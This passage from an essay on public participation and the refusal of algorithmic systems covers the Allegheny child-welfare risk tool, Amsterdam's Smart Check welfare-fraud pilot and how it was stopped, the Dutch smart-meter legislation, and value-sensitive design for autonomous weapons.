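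An earlier study shows how the interpretation of an objection can depend on who is asking. For *Toward Algorithmic Accountability in Public Services* (2019), Brown, Chouldechova and colleagues held workshops with 83 people, including affected families, agency employees and service providers. Two of the researchers, Rhema Vaithianathan and Emily Putnam-Hornstein, had helped build the Allegheny tool. According to Stapleton and colleagues, the researchers partnered with an agency developing a predictive model and asked about particular design choices.

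Brown and colleagues found that distrust of the existing system contributed to people's discomfort with algorithms, and proposed more transparency and better communication. In *Affected Community Perspectives on Algorithmic Decision-Making in Child Welfare Services*, Chouldechova (2020) reports, for example, that participants approved of offering young mothers home visits but were "wholly opposed to any mention of a statistical tool". An agency that responds only by changing its leaflet treats a possible refusal of the tool as a communication problem. It could instead ask whether it should select the mothers in some other way.

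Stapleton and colleagues recognise that working without an agency allowed them to ask the larger question, but also meant that no agency had any reason to act on the answer. Brown and colleagues had more influence over a narrower set of choices, and neither group of participants had the power to stop a tool.

### The case against predicting

*Against Predictive Optimization* (Wang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023) challenges the legitimacy of a whole class of tasks, including this one. It defines predictive optimisation as using machine learning to predict individuals' future outcomes and making decisions about them on that basis. The paper reviews 387 reports, articles and webpages, and examines eight systems closely, including the Allegheny tool. It makes seven objections:

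- A good prediction does not necessarily lead to a good decision.
- Developers often cannot measure what they really care about.
- The people in the training data may differ from those whom the system will judge.
- Social outcomes are hard to predict accurately.
- Technical adjustments cannot fully repair differences in performance between groups.
- People often have no adequate way to contest a decision.
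- People may change their behaviour in response to the system.

Wang, Kapoor and colleagues argue that these problems undermine developers' claims that their systems are accurate, fair and efficient, and that redesigning the systems does not easily fix the problems. They therefore want developers to bear the burden of showing that a system is not harmful.

The Allegheny tool is open to the objection about measurement because it predicts removal by a court, which is not the same as maltreatment. The county chose this outcome because a judge decides on removal and every party has a lawyer, which makes it reasonably independent of the agency. But judges see only the cases that reach them. The developers also compared the scores with hospital records. The rate of hospital visits for self-inflicted injury or suicide was 0.65% among children with a score of 20 and 0.03% among those with a score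 of 1. The score therefore reflects more than how courts tend to rule, though such visits were rare even in the highest-scoring group.

The available data also limit what stakeholders can contribute to a design. The county needed an outcome that its databases recorded and that was not too rare to predict. Parents might care more about whether a family gets help before a crisis, but a model cannot learn to predict that unless somebody has recorded it. Consultation can influence which records the model uses and where to set a threshold, but the data already exclude some of what people value most.

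The objection about decisions is harder to answer with accuracy statistics. We can know that a court is likely to remove a child without knowing whether an investigation will help. Dare and Gambrill raised this problem themselves when they asked what good it would do to diagnose more asthma without an effective treatment.

### What happened when agencies used scores

Defenders of risk scores can reply that unaided screening was poor. When the developers applied their model to past reports, they found that screeners had declined to investigate a quarter of the children it would have marked for investigation. Screeners had also investigated 48% of the lowest-risk cases, only 1% of which led to a removal within two years.

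*Impact Evaluation of a Predictive Risk Modeling Tool* (Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince, 2019) compared about 31,000 children reported before the launch with about 34,000 reported afterwards. The county's summary describes mixed results. The overall investigation rate did not rise, but investigations more often reached children who then needed further intervention. Among children whom the county did not investigate, repeat reports did not fall. The gap between Black and white children in opened cases narrowed, partly because the county opened more cases on white children. The narrower gap is an improvement only if an open case helps the family, because a system can also reach equality by harming more people, as the mulching satire shows.

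Rittenhouse and colleagues studied a longer period and made more comparisons. Before the launch, the county was 11 percentage points more likely to investigate a report involving a Black child than one involving a white child. The tool reduced this gap by about 3 points. It also reduced the gap in removals within three months by about 1.7 points, or nearly half. False positives and false negatives fell for both groups, but the researchers judged errors by later removals, which is also the tool's measure of success. Vaithianathan and Putnam-Hornstein are also two of the study's three authors.

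These findings are compatible with an earlier analysis that seemed to show the opposite. A 2022 Associated Press investigation, carried by the Pulitzer Center, reported that researchers at Carnegie Mellon University had found that the algorithm flagged a disproportionate number of Black children for "mandatory" investigation in its first years. The county called the research hypothetical because staff can override the tool. The Carnegie Mellon analysis considered what would happen if the score alone decided, whereas Rittenhouse and colleagues compared people using the tool with people working without it. Following the score alone can produce larger racial disparities than letting staff override it, even if using the tool helps staff reduce the disparities in their own decisions.

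The most persuasive evidence comes from a trial conducted elsewhere by Grimon and Mills and summarised by Rittenhouse and colleagues. Child-protection workers received risk scores for a randomly chosen set of cases. Access to the scores reduced the number of children who went to hospital with injuries. This outcome does not depend on an agency's decision to open a case or a court's decision to remove a child, so it partly answers the objection that good predictions may not produce good decisions. However, few of the families in the trial were Black, and we can learn little from the result about the harm that investigations do to families.

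Caseworkers may also make little use of risk scores. *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Wildeman, 2026) analysed transcripts of caseworkers' discussions. The caseworkers paid attention to very high and very low scores but disregarded those in the middle, and they seldom changed a decision to match a score. They complained that the algorithm relied too heavily on past records and lacked context, but did not object to such tools in principle.

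This evidence makes it hard to argue that risk scores always fail at what they are designed to do. It doesn't refute the parents in Stapleton and colleagues' workshops, who mostly disputed what agencies do to families after choosing them. If what agencies do is harmful, a score that finds the intended families does more damage than one that picks families at random.

### Tools in use and tools dropped

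Allegheny County still uses its tool, has updated it several times and advises other places that are considering one. The tool drew civil-rights complaints in autumn 2022. WESA (2023), a Pittsburgh public radio station, carried a report that Justice Department attorneys had urged people to file them.

Other agencies have stopped using such tools. Stapleton and colleagues note that agencies dropped many privately developed models because of high error rates and secrecy about how they worked. Illinois ended one such programme in 2017 after the head of its child-welfare agency called it unreliable, the *Chicago Tribune* reported. Oregon announced in 2022 that it would abandon a tool inspired by Allegheny's, weeks after the Associated Press investigation. Officials told the AP that a new screening process would make decisions better and more racially equitable. Both states' reasons concerned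 how well the tools worked, and both continued to screen reports by other means.

Officials in St. Paul, Minnesota, planned an algorithm to identify children at risk of entering the juvenile justice system, but a group of parents and teachers organised against it and blocked it.

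## Amsterdam's welfare-fraud model: advice to stop, and the decision to continue

In March 2022 a council representing welfare recipients advised Amsterdam to abandon a model for detecting incorrect benefit applications. The city continued, took unusual care over the model's fairness, tried it on real applicants and then dropped it because of the results. Officials shared their code and records with journalists, so we can compare the effect of the objection with that of the measurements.

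### Why the city wanted a model

When somebody in Amsterdam applies for welfare, a caseworker checks the application and may pass it to investigators, who can demand bank records, summon the applicant to city hall and visit the applicant's home unannounced. More than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), a joint investigation by three news organisations. Harry Bodaar, a former fraud investigator who now advises the city on welfare policy, said that in such cases the city may have "wrongly harassed people".

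The city began designing the model, called Smart Check, in 2019. It wanted to investigate fewer applicants and find errors in a larger share of the cases it investigated. One internal document projected savings of €2.4 million a year. Recipients must repay any money the city overpays them, and the document also projected that up to 125 people would avoid debt collection, so protecting applicants was part of the model's purpose.

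Officials knew such projects could go badly wrong. The national government had used an algorithm to look for childcare-benefit fraud and wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents, most of them migrants or the children of migrants. The government resigned over the scandal in 2021. Amsterdam itself had once used a "Fraud Scorecard" that treated education, neighbourhood, parenthood and gender as risk factors.

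### Fifteen features and 3,400 old cases

Smart Check calculated a risk score from 15 features, such as an applicant's assets, earlier benefits and number of addresses on file. The designers left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid details such as postcodes that might stand in for them. They chose an explainable boosting machine, a type of model whose reasoning people can inspect. In its simplest form, it adds up a separate contribution from each feature:

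risk = σ(b + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + f₁₅(x₁₅))

Here the x's are the applicant's details, b is a starting value, and σ turns the total into a number between 0 and 1, as in the Bradley–Terry model. Training determines each f. An official can plot any f as a curve to see, for example, how much a fourth address raises the score. The model flagged anyone whose risk was above 0.56.

The city trained the model on 3,400 past investigations. Lighthouse Reports' technical analysis, *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, identifies two weaknesses in these data. First, the city admitted that its staff had labelled cases partly by subjective judgement. Second, the cases were unrepresentative because somebody had already found a reason to investigate them. More than half were labelled "investigation worthy", whereas the existing process flagged only about 7% of people.

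### The Participation Council's advice

The Participation Council had up to 15 members, including benefit recipients and representatives of interest groups. It could advise the city on welfare whether or not officials had asked. City employees presented Smart Check to it in autumn 2021, and two more meetings followed. The members got the city to cut the number of variables and remove age. But in March 2022 they wrote that the experiment affected citizens' fundamental rights and "should be discontinued". They had no further part in developing Smart Check.

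The city's account on its research website, Open Research Amsterdam, lists three reasons for this advice. The Participation Council thought that variables such as year of birth were discriminatory, that the use of personal data was disproportionate, and that the city was applying algorithms to citizens' data without transparency or democratic control. Removing variables partly answered the first objection. The city also took more care to show that it was using personal data responsibly, but this did not answer the objection that it should not be using the data for this task.

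That claim relied on an estimate that only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. The argument can be set out as follows:

1. Using people's personal data to judge whether they might be cheating intrudes on their rights.
2. Smart Check would do this to every applicant, although about 97 in 100 are not committing fraud.
3. An intrusion on so many people is justified only by a large enough benefit.
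4. Catching more of the remaining 3% is not a large enough benefit.
5. Therefore, Smart Check is disproportionate.

The 3% figure is plausible. If the existing process flagged about 7% of people and more than half of investigations found nothing, then investigations found a problem with roughly 3% of people. But investigators can find fraud only among the people they investigate, so the true rate may be higher. Smart Check was also meant to catch honest mistakes, which can leave people in debt, so counting only fraud understates its possible benefit.

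The city made the opposite claim about proportionality in *Researchworthiness*, its entry in the national Algorithm Register, arguing that a more accurate model would lead to fewer unnecessary investigations. It was comparing Smart Check with its caseworkers, who also look at every application. The Participation Council was asking whether fraud was a serious enough problem to justify scoring applicants at all. Better accuracy would strengthen the city's case, but it would not settle the Council's question, because even a perfect model could catch only the fraud that existed.

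The city's data protection officer, the Amsterdam Personal Data Commission and the consulting firm Deloitte had all approved the project, and the city continued. On Arnstein's ladder of participation, this was placation. Paul de Koning, the consultant who managed the pilot, doubted that the whole Participation Council would ever have supported Smart Check, because there was "too much emotion in that group" about the benefits system. De Koning joined after the council gave its advice and was speaking in hindsight. But if the members were certain to oppose Smart Check and the city was free to ignore them, consulting them could only have changed the design.

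### Which applicants bear the mistakes

In May 2022, two months after the letter, the city's analysts tested the first version of the model on recent applications. Investigators rechecked the cases it flagged, without consequences for the applicants. The model wrongly flagged people with a non-Western nationality almost twice as often as people with a Western one, and men 14% more often than women. The city then tested its caseworkers in the same way, which agencies rarely do. The caseworkers wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often.

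Whether a model counts as biased depends on how we measure its mistakes. Lighthouse Reports published these figures for the first version:

| Measure | Non-Dutch applicants | Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Share flagged, out of all applicants in the group | 53.04% | 34.58% |
| False positive share: wrongly flagged, out of all applicants in the group | 17.68% | 13.70% |
| False positive rate: wrongly flagged, out of those not worth investigating | 43.88% | 25.86% |
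| False discovery rate: wrongly flagged, out of those flagged | 33.33% | 39.60% |

By the false positive share, the model was biased against non-Dutch applicants, who were 29% more likely to be wrongly flagged. By the false discovery rate, it was biased against Dutch applicants, because a larger share of the flags against them were mistaken. Both descriptions are accurate, and a simple formula connects them:

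false positive share = share flagged × false discovery rate

The model wrongly flagged about 17.7% of non-Dutch applicants (53.04% flagged × 33.33% of those flags wrong) and about 13.7% of Dutch applicants (34.58% × 39.60%). Its flags were more often correct for non-Dutch applicants, but it flagged so many more of them that a larger share of the group was wrongly flagged.

The formula also shows that two groups can match on both measures only if the model flags the same share of each. The published figures imply that about 60% of the non-Dutch applicants in the data and 47% of the Dutch ones had been labelled worth investigating. A model that matched the groups on both measures would therefore have to miss a larger share of the labelled cases among non-Dutch applicants. Deciding which of these inequalities matters most takes more than a technical argument.

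The city chose to equalise the false positive share because a needless investigation harms the person investigated. It thought the false discovery rate focused too narrowly on efficiency. The choice was sensible and took applicants' interests seriously. But, as in the mulching satire, none of these measures can show whether the system should be selecting anyone.

### Correcting the training data

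The team knew that the city would cancel Smart Check if they could not correct the bias. They used reweighting, which changes how much each past case counts in training. Among the cases labelled worth investigating, they gave more weight to those involving people with a Western nationality and less to those involving people with a non-Western one. They did the reverse for the other cases.

For example, suppose the data contain 100 people from each group, and the label "worth investigating" applies to 40 Western and 60 non-Western people. If each of the 40 counts as 1.25 cases and each of the 60 as 0.83, both groups have the equivalent of 50 such cases. Among people without the label, the 60 Western people count as 0.83 each and the 40 non-Western people as 1.25, which also gives 50 per group. Nationality then no longer predicts the label, so features related to nationality are less useful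 for predicting it.

In tests, reweighting almost eliminated the difference in false positive share between Western and non-Western nationals. The model also seemed to identify cases 20% more accurately than caseworkers. But the city had corrected only for nationality. Full-time parents had already been more likely to be wrongly flagged than people without children, and that gap grew. The gap in the false discovery rate between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants also grew.

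Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who had been advising the city informally, warned that the balanced totals might hide unfairness to smaller groups, such as women with a migration background. This is hard to check because six yes-or-no characteristics produce 64 combinations, and even 1,600 applications would average only 25 for each.

De Zwart's more basic objection was that a government should not use records of people's past behaviour to judge what they will do, which no amount of data could change. De Zwart told the journalists that the city had "used all the tools in the responsible-AI tool kit" on "something that is fundamentally a bad idea".

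### The pilot

In 2023 the city ran nearly 1,600 live applications through Smart Check. The city's records give April as the start of the pilot, while Lighthouse Reports gives June. The model did not reject anyone by itself. One enforcement worker checked each flag, a second investigated if necessary, and an employee from another department made the final decision. Unlike in the earlier tests, a flag could now lead to a real investigation.

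The city had hoped to investigate fewer people, but the model flagged more. According to Lighthouse Reports, its flags were hardly more likely to be right than those of the existing process. The bias also returned, but in the opposite direction. Women were 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch applicants were more likely than non-Dutch ones. Caseworkers had also wrongly flagged both groups too often.

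Lighthouse Reports thinks the model flagged too many applications because its threshold was too low for a population in which far fewer applications warranted investigation than in the training data. If 70 of 1,000 applications were worth investigating, a model with the first version's error rates for Dutch applicants would flag about 31 of the 70, but also about 240 of the other 930. Almost nine in ten flags would be mistaken, compared with four in ten in the published figures. A higher threshold could have reduced this problem, but the reversed bias is harder to explain.

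Open Research Amsterdam gives a more favourable account of the pilot. It says the final evaluation found that Smart Check appeared to perform better than the old method, with fewer false positives, but that the analysis of bias was inconclusive. Lighthouse Reports has stronger evidence on performance, because it published its code and the aggregate data, while the city's account includes no figures. However, the journalists had to rely on the city to run their tests, because privacy law prevented the city from sharing applicants' records.

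The two accounts may be compatible on bias. Suppose the model wrongly flagged 10% of 800 men and 12.2% of 800 women. Even if the model treated men and women alike, a gap at least this large would arise by chance about one time in six. Such a gap would be a good reason to worry about discrimination, but only weak evidence of it. De Koning said the city could not "definitely" say that the model was not discriminating.

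### Which procedure stopped it

In early November 2023, de Zwart formally recommended ending the project. De Zwart argued that Smart Check carried an inevitable risk of automating unequal treatment, and that the city had not shown it to be useful enough to justify that risk. Later that month Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman responsible for social affairs, announced the end of the pilot because the city could not be certain of preventing unintended discrimination. The team would have liked about another year to refine the model. The elected city council endorsed the decision to stop on 17 April 2024. The city estimated that it had spent €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

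The bias test led the city to stop the project, which the Participation Council's advice had not done. The team had accepted in advance that bias could end the project, they measured it, and a politician who had to answer to the city council acted on the result. The city dropped Smart Check despite the money already spent on it, contrary to what the sunk-cost effect might lead us to expect. Politics also mattered. Groot Wassink later told the city council that other parties would have been right to criticise a pilot that showed "enormous bias", and Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* describes officials ending the project "as political pressure mounted".

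But the decision to continue depended only on the model's performance. De Koning said of the reweighted model, "Because it was fair … we could continue the process." If the model had performed as well in the pilot, the city would probably have continued, and the objection about proportionality would have been just as strong. The pilot results did support the Participation Council's separate fear of discrimination. Anke van der Vliet, a long-standing member, said this was "precisely one of the reasons" the council had opposed a pilot. Stopping in March 2022 would have spared some applicants a needless investigation.

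The city council was better suited than the Participation Council to decide whether Amsterdam should score applicants, because the Participation Council was unelected and other residents also have an interest in how the city spends welfare money. But city council members learned of the project only in March 2023, the month originally set for the pilot to begin. Elisabeth IJmker, a Green member, felt that they were "being informed" rather than asked to vote. She was glad that staff had followed so many protocols, but worried that these obscured political questions, such as what kind of profiling the city considers justified. If elected politicians should settle such questions, the city council should have done so before the pilot.

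### How the city described the consultation

The city later presented Smart Check as an example of public participation. Open Research Amsterdam's *Use cases of citizen participation on AI in Amsterdam* says that the Participation Council "provided valuable input on the design and use of this algorithm", but doesn't mention that the council advised the city to stop. Open Research Amsterdam's *Guidelines for citizen participation on AI* adds that the city eventually discontinued the algorithm, but also leaves out the advice. The guidelines do acknowledge that the city will sometimes decide against what citizens want.

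The city's longer account openly reports the advice to stop and the reasons for it, but still concludes that the Participation Council was able to "participate meaningfully". Smart Check had ended by then, so the consultation reflected well on how the city involved people rather than on the model. While the project was running, the city cited the bias analysis and several impact assessments in support of it in its Algorithm Register entry, and did not mention the Participation Council. If anything ratified Smart Check's purpose, it was probably these technical and legal reviews.

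The city council abolished the Participation Council in January 2024. According to the official notice, Gemeente Amsterdam (2024), an evaluation had found that the system was not working properly, and the city would prepare a new one and meanwhile consult organisations that represent welfare recipients. The notice does not link the decision to Smart Check.

### What the human-rights assessment asks

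One of the assessments the city completed was the IAMA, a Dutch impact assessment for human rights and algorithms. The Government of the Netherlands' *Impact Assessment Fundamental rights and algorithms* (2022), an English edition of the IAMA's first version, begins with the question "Why?", which covers the reasons for an algorithm and its objectives and values. Later parts deal with the data, the algorithm and how officials will use it. The last part covers which fundamental rights the algorithm infringes, how seriously, and with what justification. An organisation completes the assessment successfully only if all the answers are satisfactory and the part on rights comes out positive, so on paper an IAMA can end in refusal.

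The outcome of an IAMA depends partly on who answers its questions. The second version of *Impact Assessment Mensenrechten en Algoritmes* (Gerards, Muis and colleagues, 2026) describes the IAMA as a tool for discussion and decision-making among people involved in developing or using an algorithm. These people know the project well, but they have usually already seen a reason for it. They may sincerely judge an intrusion justified when the people subject to it would not. In Amsterdam, the Participation Council had objected to the infringement of rights in its letter, but the city was free to weigh that infringement differently.

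A ministerial letter published on Officiële bekendmakingen, the Dutch government's site for official notices, recommended the IAMA and said the ministry was exploring how to make human-rights assessments more binding for certain algorithms. According to NL Digital Government, the second version of the IAMA also matches the EU AI Act's requirement for a fundamental-rights assessment of high-risk systems, though it stresses that the IAMA is not a simple checklist. A binding assessment would make it harder for an organisation to ignore a negative answer, but it wouldn't by itself give affected people a part in reaching that answer.

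### Going back to caseworkers

Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on Smart Check, was troubled by the decision to stop, which he saw as "a decision to go back to the analog process", with biases of its own. Jiahao Chen, a consultant on ethical AI, asked why we hold AI systems to a higher standard than people, and observed that nobody had tried to correct the caseworkers' bias systematically. Both are right that refusing a model does not protect applicants from unfair treatment. Without Smart Check, caseworkers would decide whom to investigate, and the city's own tests had shown that this process was biased.

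This is a good argument for fixing the old process, but a weaker one for keeping Smart Check. During the pilot, the model was biased in the same direction as the caseworkers and flagged more people, so applicants probably lost little when the city returned to human screening. They may have lost the chance of a better model later. If the city had saved €2.4 million a year, as it forecast, it would have recovered the estimated cost in less than three months. Another advantage of a model is that its designers can test every version, although Henk Kroon of the Amsterdam Welfare Association feared that officials would "hide themselves behind digital walls" and make mistakes harder to correct.

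The critics also objected to the old process. When the journalists asked about its discrimination, van der Vliet replied, "But we have always said that." Van der Vliet and other advocates wanted the city to deal with the rising cost of living, the burden of documenting every change in people's circumstances, and its own distrust of recipients. De Zwart suggested an algorithm to find people who are entitled to welfare but do not apply. IJmker mentioned hiring more staff to make personal contact with residents. Some of these ideas might have done more good than Smart Check, but, as with the alternatives in child welfare, officials would still have to choose whom to investigate. Until 2007 Amsterdam had avoided that choice by visiting every applicant at home.

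In a 2024 draft letter to its council, *Afdoening motie 780 van het lid Veldhuyzen van de Lijst Ahmadi-Veldhuyzen*, Gemeente Amsterdam said it would try adding random checks to those prompted by suspicion, to find out whether bias plays a role. Random checks can show how often errors occur among people nobody suspects, which records of past investigations cannot. They also subject some people to a check for no particular reason. The city also promised lower fines and a clearer distinction between deliberate abuse and honest mistakes.

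The city had also promised a report on human bias in the welfare process, but by June 2025 had postponed it several times. "We're not going to do that anymore," Bodaar said of using AI to evaluate welfare applicants.

Other Dutch authorities still have to decide whether to use risk-profiling algorithms. In June 2026 Amnesty International called for a ban on them in government and asked public bodies to stop using them immediately (van Trigt, 2026, *Amnesty International*). In July NL Digital Government announced a technical agreement on managing bias and discrimination in profiling algorithms. Hilde Weerts, a computer scientist at Eindhoven University of Technology who took part in that initiative, has some sympathy for both positions. In Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won’t fix algorithmic discrimination*, she explains that fairness methods can measure a difference between groups but cannot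 determine whether there is a good reason for it. She believes profiling could be done properly in some cases, but questions whether developing and running such an algorithm with all the necessary experts is worth the cost, when governments might do better to prevent fraud.

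## Value-sensitive design: Dutch smart meters and autonomous weapons

Amsterdam tried to make a controversial model respect values such as fairness. Value-sensitive design is a general method for doing this while a technology is still being designed, and it explicitly allows a team to decide against building anything. Batya Friedman and others developed it in the United States from the 1990s, and *Value Sensitive Design* (Friedman and Hendry, 2019) is the standard account. Advocates of the method often cite the smart energy meters that the Dutch government tried to make compulsory. Autonomous weapons are a harder test, because many of their opponents object to the task itself.

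### How a value becomes a design requirement

For Friedman and Hendry, a value is whatever is "important to people in their lives", especially if it has a moral side. A team studies values through three kinds of investigation, moving back and forth between them:

- In conceptual investigations, the team works out whom a technology affects, which values are at stake and what those values mean.
- In empirical investigations, it uses interviews, surveys, observation or experiments to learn how people understand the values and choose between them.
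- In technical investigations, it examines which values an existing technology helps or hinders, or develops new features to support the chosen values.

Direct stakeholders interact with a technology, while indirect stakeholders are affected by it without using it. With an electricity meter, the direct stakeholders include the resident who reads it and the company staff who process the readings. A guest is an indirect stakeholder, because the readings may show that somebody was in the house. *A Survey of Value Sensitive Design Methods* (Friedman, Hendry and Borning, 2017) advises teams to list as many indirect groups as they can, then prioritize people the technology affects strongly and large groups it affects somewhat.

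A value such as privacy is too general for an engineer to build. Van den Hoven (2017), in *Ethics for the Digital Age*, therefore recommends breaking values down until they yield "moral specs", requirements as definite as those for speed or storage. One way to do so is a values hierarchy, a scheme from the philosopher Ibo van de Poel that places norms between values and design requirements. Applied to a smart meter, it might look like this:

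| Level | Privacy in a smart meter |
|---|---|
| Value | People decide what others may learn about them |
| Norm | Energy companies learn no more about life in a home than their work requires, unless the resident agrees |
| Design requirements | Detailed readings stay on a display inside the home; the company receives only occasional totals; residents can withdraw their consent at any time |

Each row gives a reason for the row below but does not determine it. A team could start from the same value and derive the weaker norm that a company must ask before it shares readings with other firms. That norm would let the company collect as much as it liked for itself, so it matters a great deal who chooses the norm.

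*Smart metering and privacy in Europe* (Cuijpers and Koops, 2012) describes technical research in which meter readings taken every few minutes or seconds revealed which appliances people were using, and could even identify a film on their television. Daily readings reveal less, but can still show when a home is empty. An empirical study at Delft University of Technology, described in *Privacy determines whether new technology is accepted in the home* (2014), found that acceptance of smart meters depended mostly on privacy, then on active consent to passing on data, then on whether the data were correct. For home energy-management systems, privacy came third, after efficiency and ease of use.

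### Why the Senate refused compulsory meters

*Good standards for smart meters* (Hoenkamp and Huitema, 2012) reports that the Dutch government had been preparing to introduce smart meters since 2005. European law called for meters that would show people their actual energy use and so help them save. The two bills that the government began putting before parliament in January 2008 went much further. Every household would have to accept a meter that sent the grid operator quarter-hourly readings for electricity and hourly readings for gas. Operators would also be able to cut off supply remotely. Refusing a meter would be an economic offence, punishable by a fine of up to €17,000 or up to six months in prison.

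The Dutch Data Protection Authority objected that the proposal broke the Data Protection Act. The minister of economic affairs then added a rule requiring operators to get a customer's explicit consent before passing hourly or quarter-hourly readings to energy suppliers. Operators would still collect those readings and send suppliers daily ones without asking. The change satisfied the authority, and the lower house passed both bills in July 2008.

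The Dutch consumers' association suspected that complying with this Act was not enough to protect privacy. It commissioned Cuijpers and Koops, legal scholars at Tilburg University, to test the proposal against Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private and family life, the home and correspondence. A government may interfere with this right only if the law provides for it and the interference is necessary for an aim such as the country's economic well-being. To be necessary, the interference must meet a pressing social need, its benefits must be in reasonable proportion to the harm, and there must be no less intrusive way to achieve them. Cuijpers and Koops concluded that the compulsory roll-out and the detailed readings both failed this test. An in-home display might help people save energy just as well without sending any readings outside the house.

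On 7 April 2009 the Senate refused to accept the bills unless the government changed them. According to Cuijpers and Koops, the compulsion and the threat of prison alarmed senators most. Cuijpers and Koops are partly describing the influence of their own report, but the parliamentary record supports them. Speaking in the Senate that day for the Socialist Party and the Party for the Animals, Reuten (2009, *Behandeling wetsvoorstellen over “slimme energiemeters”*) listed their report first among the information that the lower house had lacked.

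Reuten supported the aim of saving energy but argued that the bills could not meet Article 8. The minister had accepted that they interfered with privacy, which she justified on grounds of economic well-being. But she had also conceded that both the expected energy saving, of up to 2%, and the main financial benefit were uncertain, so Reuten concluded that the justification failed. An uncertain benefit is a poor reason to threaten people with prison for refusing a large intrusion, though it can sometimes justify a small one. Various senators also feared that hackers might intercept the data (van Staden ten Brink, *Dutch Senate blocks mandatory meters*, 2009).

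BEUC, the umbrella organisation for European consumer groups, wrote to correct a statement reportedly made in the Senate that BEUC favoured compulsory meters. It said it was still finalising its position, so any such statement "must be based on wrong assumptions".

### A right to refuse

The Dutch Senate can pass or reject a bill but cannot amend it. It can, however, use the threat of rejection to make a minister promise a second bill that amends the first. The government introduced two such bills in 2010, and they gave households four choices:

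- keep the old meter;
- have a smart meter but tell the operator to stop reading it;
- accept a standard set of readings;
- agree to more detailed readings, with the right to withdraw consent later.

The standard set consists of one reading a year for the bill, one every two months for an overview of energy use, and others when somebody moves house or changes supplier, or when the operator needs them for technical management. The Senate passed the original bills, with these changes, in February 2011.

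The first plan made it a crime for households to refuse a smart meter, but the second let them decline one. Households gained this choice because the Senate had refused to approve the first plan, and its refusal was binding. The plan was then redesigned. The Senate had objected to making the meters mandatory and to routinely collecting detailed readings, but not to smart meters themselves. By the end of 2016, nearly three million Dutch households had one.

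In Privacy First's *Opt-in, now that's clever!*, the computer scientist Jaap-Henk Hoepman doubted that the new rules improved privacy, and argued that people should have to opt in to smart metering rather than opt out. Cuijpers and Koops thought the new law much better, but worried that the government might put pressure on people to accept the meters if too many refused. European law set a target of 80% coverage by 2020 wherever a cost-benefit assessment was positive.

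### How advocates tell the story

Researchers who favour designing for values usually present the episode as a failure of design. *Stakeholder values and platform wars* attributes the delay to inattention to stakeholders' values. *Responsible innovation for smart metering standardisation* says people did not accept the meter at first because its developers had neglected privacy and informed consent, but accepted it once the developers took these into account. Van den Hoven argues that if engineers had built in privacy from the start, the problems "would probably not have arisen".

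Van den Hoven draws the same lesson from two other projects. The Dutch Senate rejected a national system of electronic patient records after ten years of preparation and an estimated €300 million of investment. The preparation had included consulting stakeholders. Google ended its Google Glass project in 2015 after the public objected to glasses that could secretly take pictures. In all three cases, people outside the design team objected to the product, and van den Hoven advises designing the next one so that they have no reason to object.

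For smart meters, this advice is partly right. The final rules dropped routine detailed readings, and the designers could have done so in 2008. But it was not engineers who decided to make the meter compulsory and to punish refusal. Reuten also raised objections that better data protection would not have addressed. The senator argued that people should decide for themselves whether to take a financial risk on a new meter and whether to scrap an old one that worked.

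Friedman and Hendry have a broader reply because they count policy as a form of technology, so for them a legal right to refuse could be part of a good design. This makes it easier for the method to include a no-build option for each household, but only if the people using the method can influence the law. An engineer working to the ministry's specification, for example, could not have removed the prison sentence.

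### Could a team reject an autonomous weapon?

Once activated, an autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. The philosopher Steven Umbrello has proposed using value-sensitive design to keep such weapons under meaningful human control, and thinks that people who call for a ban give too little attention to military planning and engineering requirements. On one philosophical account, people have meaningful control if the weapon responds to the relevant moral reasons and at least one person involved in its design or use understands what it can do and can answer for the result.

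The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of non-governmental organisations, has sought a ban instead. The two approaches can overlap. In 2021 the International Committee of the Red Cross recommended prohibiting autonomous weapons that target people or behave unpredictably, and restricting the rest.

Value-sensitive design can be applied to weapons. Friedman and Hendry cite Cummings (2006), who applied just-war theory to the user interface of missile systems. Just-war theory requires attackers to distinguish combatants from civilians and to keep harm in proportion to the military aim. It can therefore guide the design of a weapon, or give grounds for condemning one that cannot meet these standards.

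A values hierarchy shows where a team might arrive at a refusal. Suppose that everyone agrees on the value of human responsibility for killing, but the team considers two different norms:

| Norm | Design requirements | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A commander must be able to answer for every attack | Limits on place, time and type of target; a record of each attack; a way to call it off | Engineers can build the weapon |
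| A person must judge each decision to kill someone | The weapon never fires at people until an operator has confirmed the target | No weapon may select and attack people by itself |

The second norm would in effect ban autonomous weapons that target people, though it would permit a system that shoots down missiles. The method can therefore lead to a decision not to build, but the team has largely decided whether to build by the time it has chosen the norm. In the technical work that follows, the team only checks whether a particular weapon complies.

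Stakeholder analysis gives some support to the stricter norm. The people a weapon might kill are indirect stakeholders, and nobody has more at stake. Friedman and colleagues recommend giving priority to such people, especially on moral issues, and finding advocates for those who cannot take part. A team that took this advice seriously would hear from civilians in war zones as well as from the officers who want the weapon.

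One technique in value-sensitive design works almost like a veto. A "value dam" removes any option to which even a small share of stakeholders strongly object. As a rule,

keep option x only if s(x) < t

where s(x) is the share who strongly object and t is a threshold. Friedman and colleagues mention thresholds of about 7–10%, but regard the right level as an open question.

Suppose t is 10%, and three designs for a weapon draw strong objections from 15%, 30% and 60% of the people consulted. The rule removes all three. If 12% strongly object to the option of building no weapon, perhaps because they expect the weapon to protect soldiers, the rule removes that option too. The team can then choose refusal only if it treats refusal as the default when every design fails. The result also depends on whom the team asks, since a survey of officers might find hardly any strong objections.

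Van den Hoven argues that if we cannot meet two moral obligations now, but innovation could let us meet both later, we have a duty to innovate. He counts new laws and institutions as innovations, so this duty does not necessarily favour building a new system. For someone who wants to protect soldiers and also keep human judgement over killing, it could lead to a treaty as easily as to a better-controlled weapon. A treaty could also bind rival manufacturers and other countries, which a design team cannot do by refusing to build its own weapon.

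### Whose values, and by what standard?

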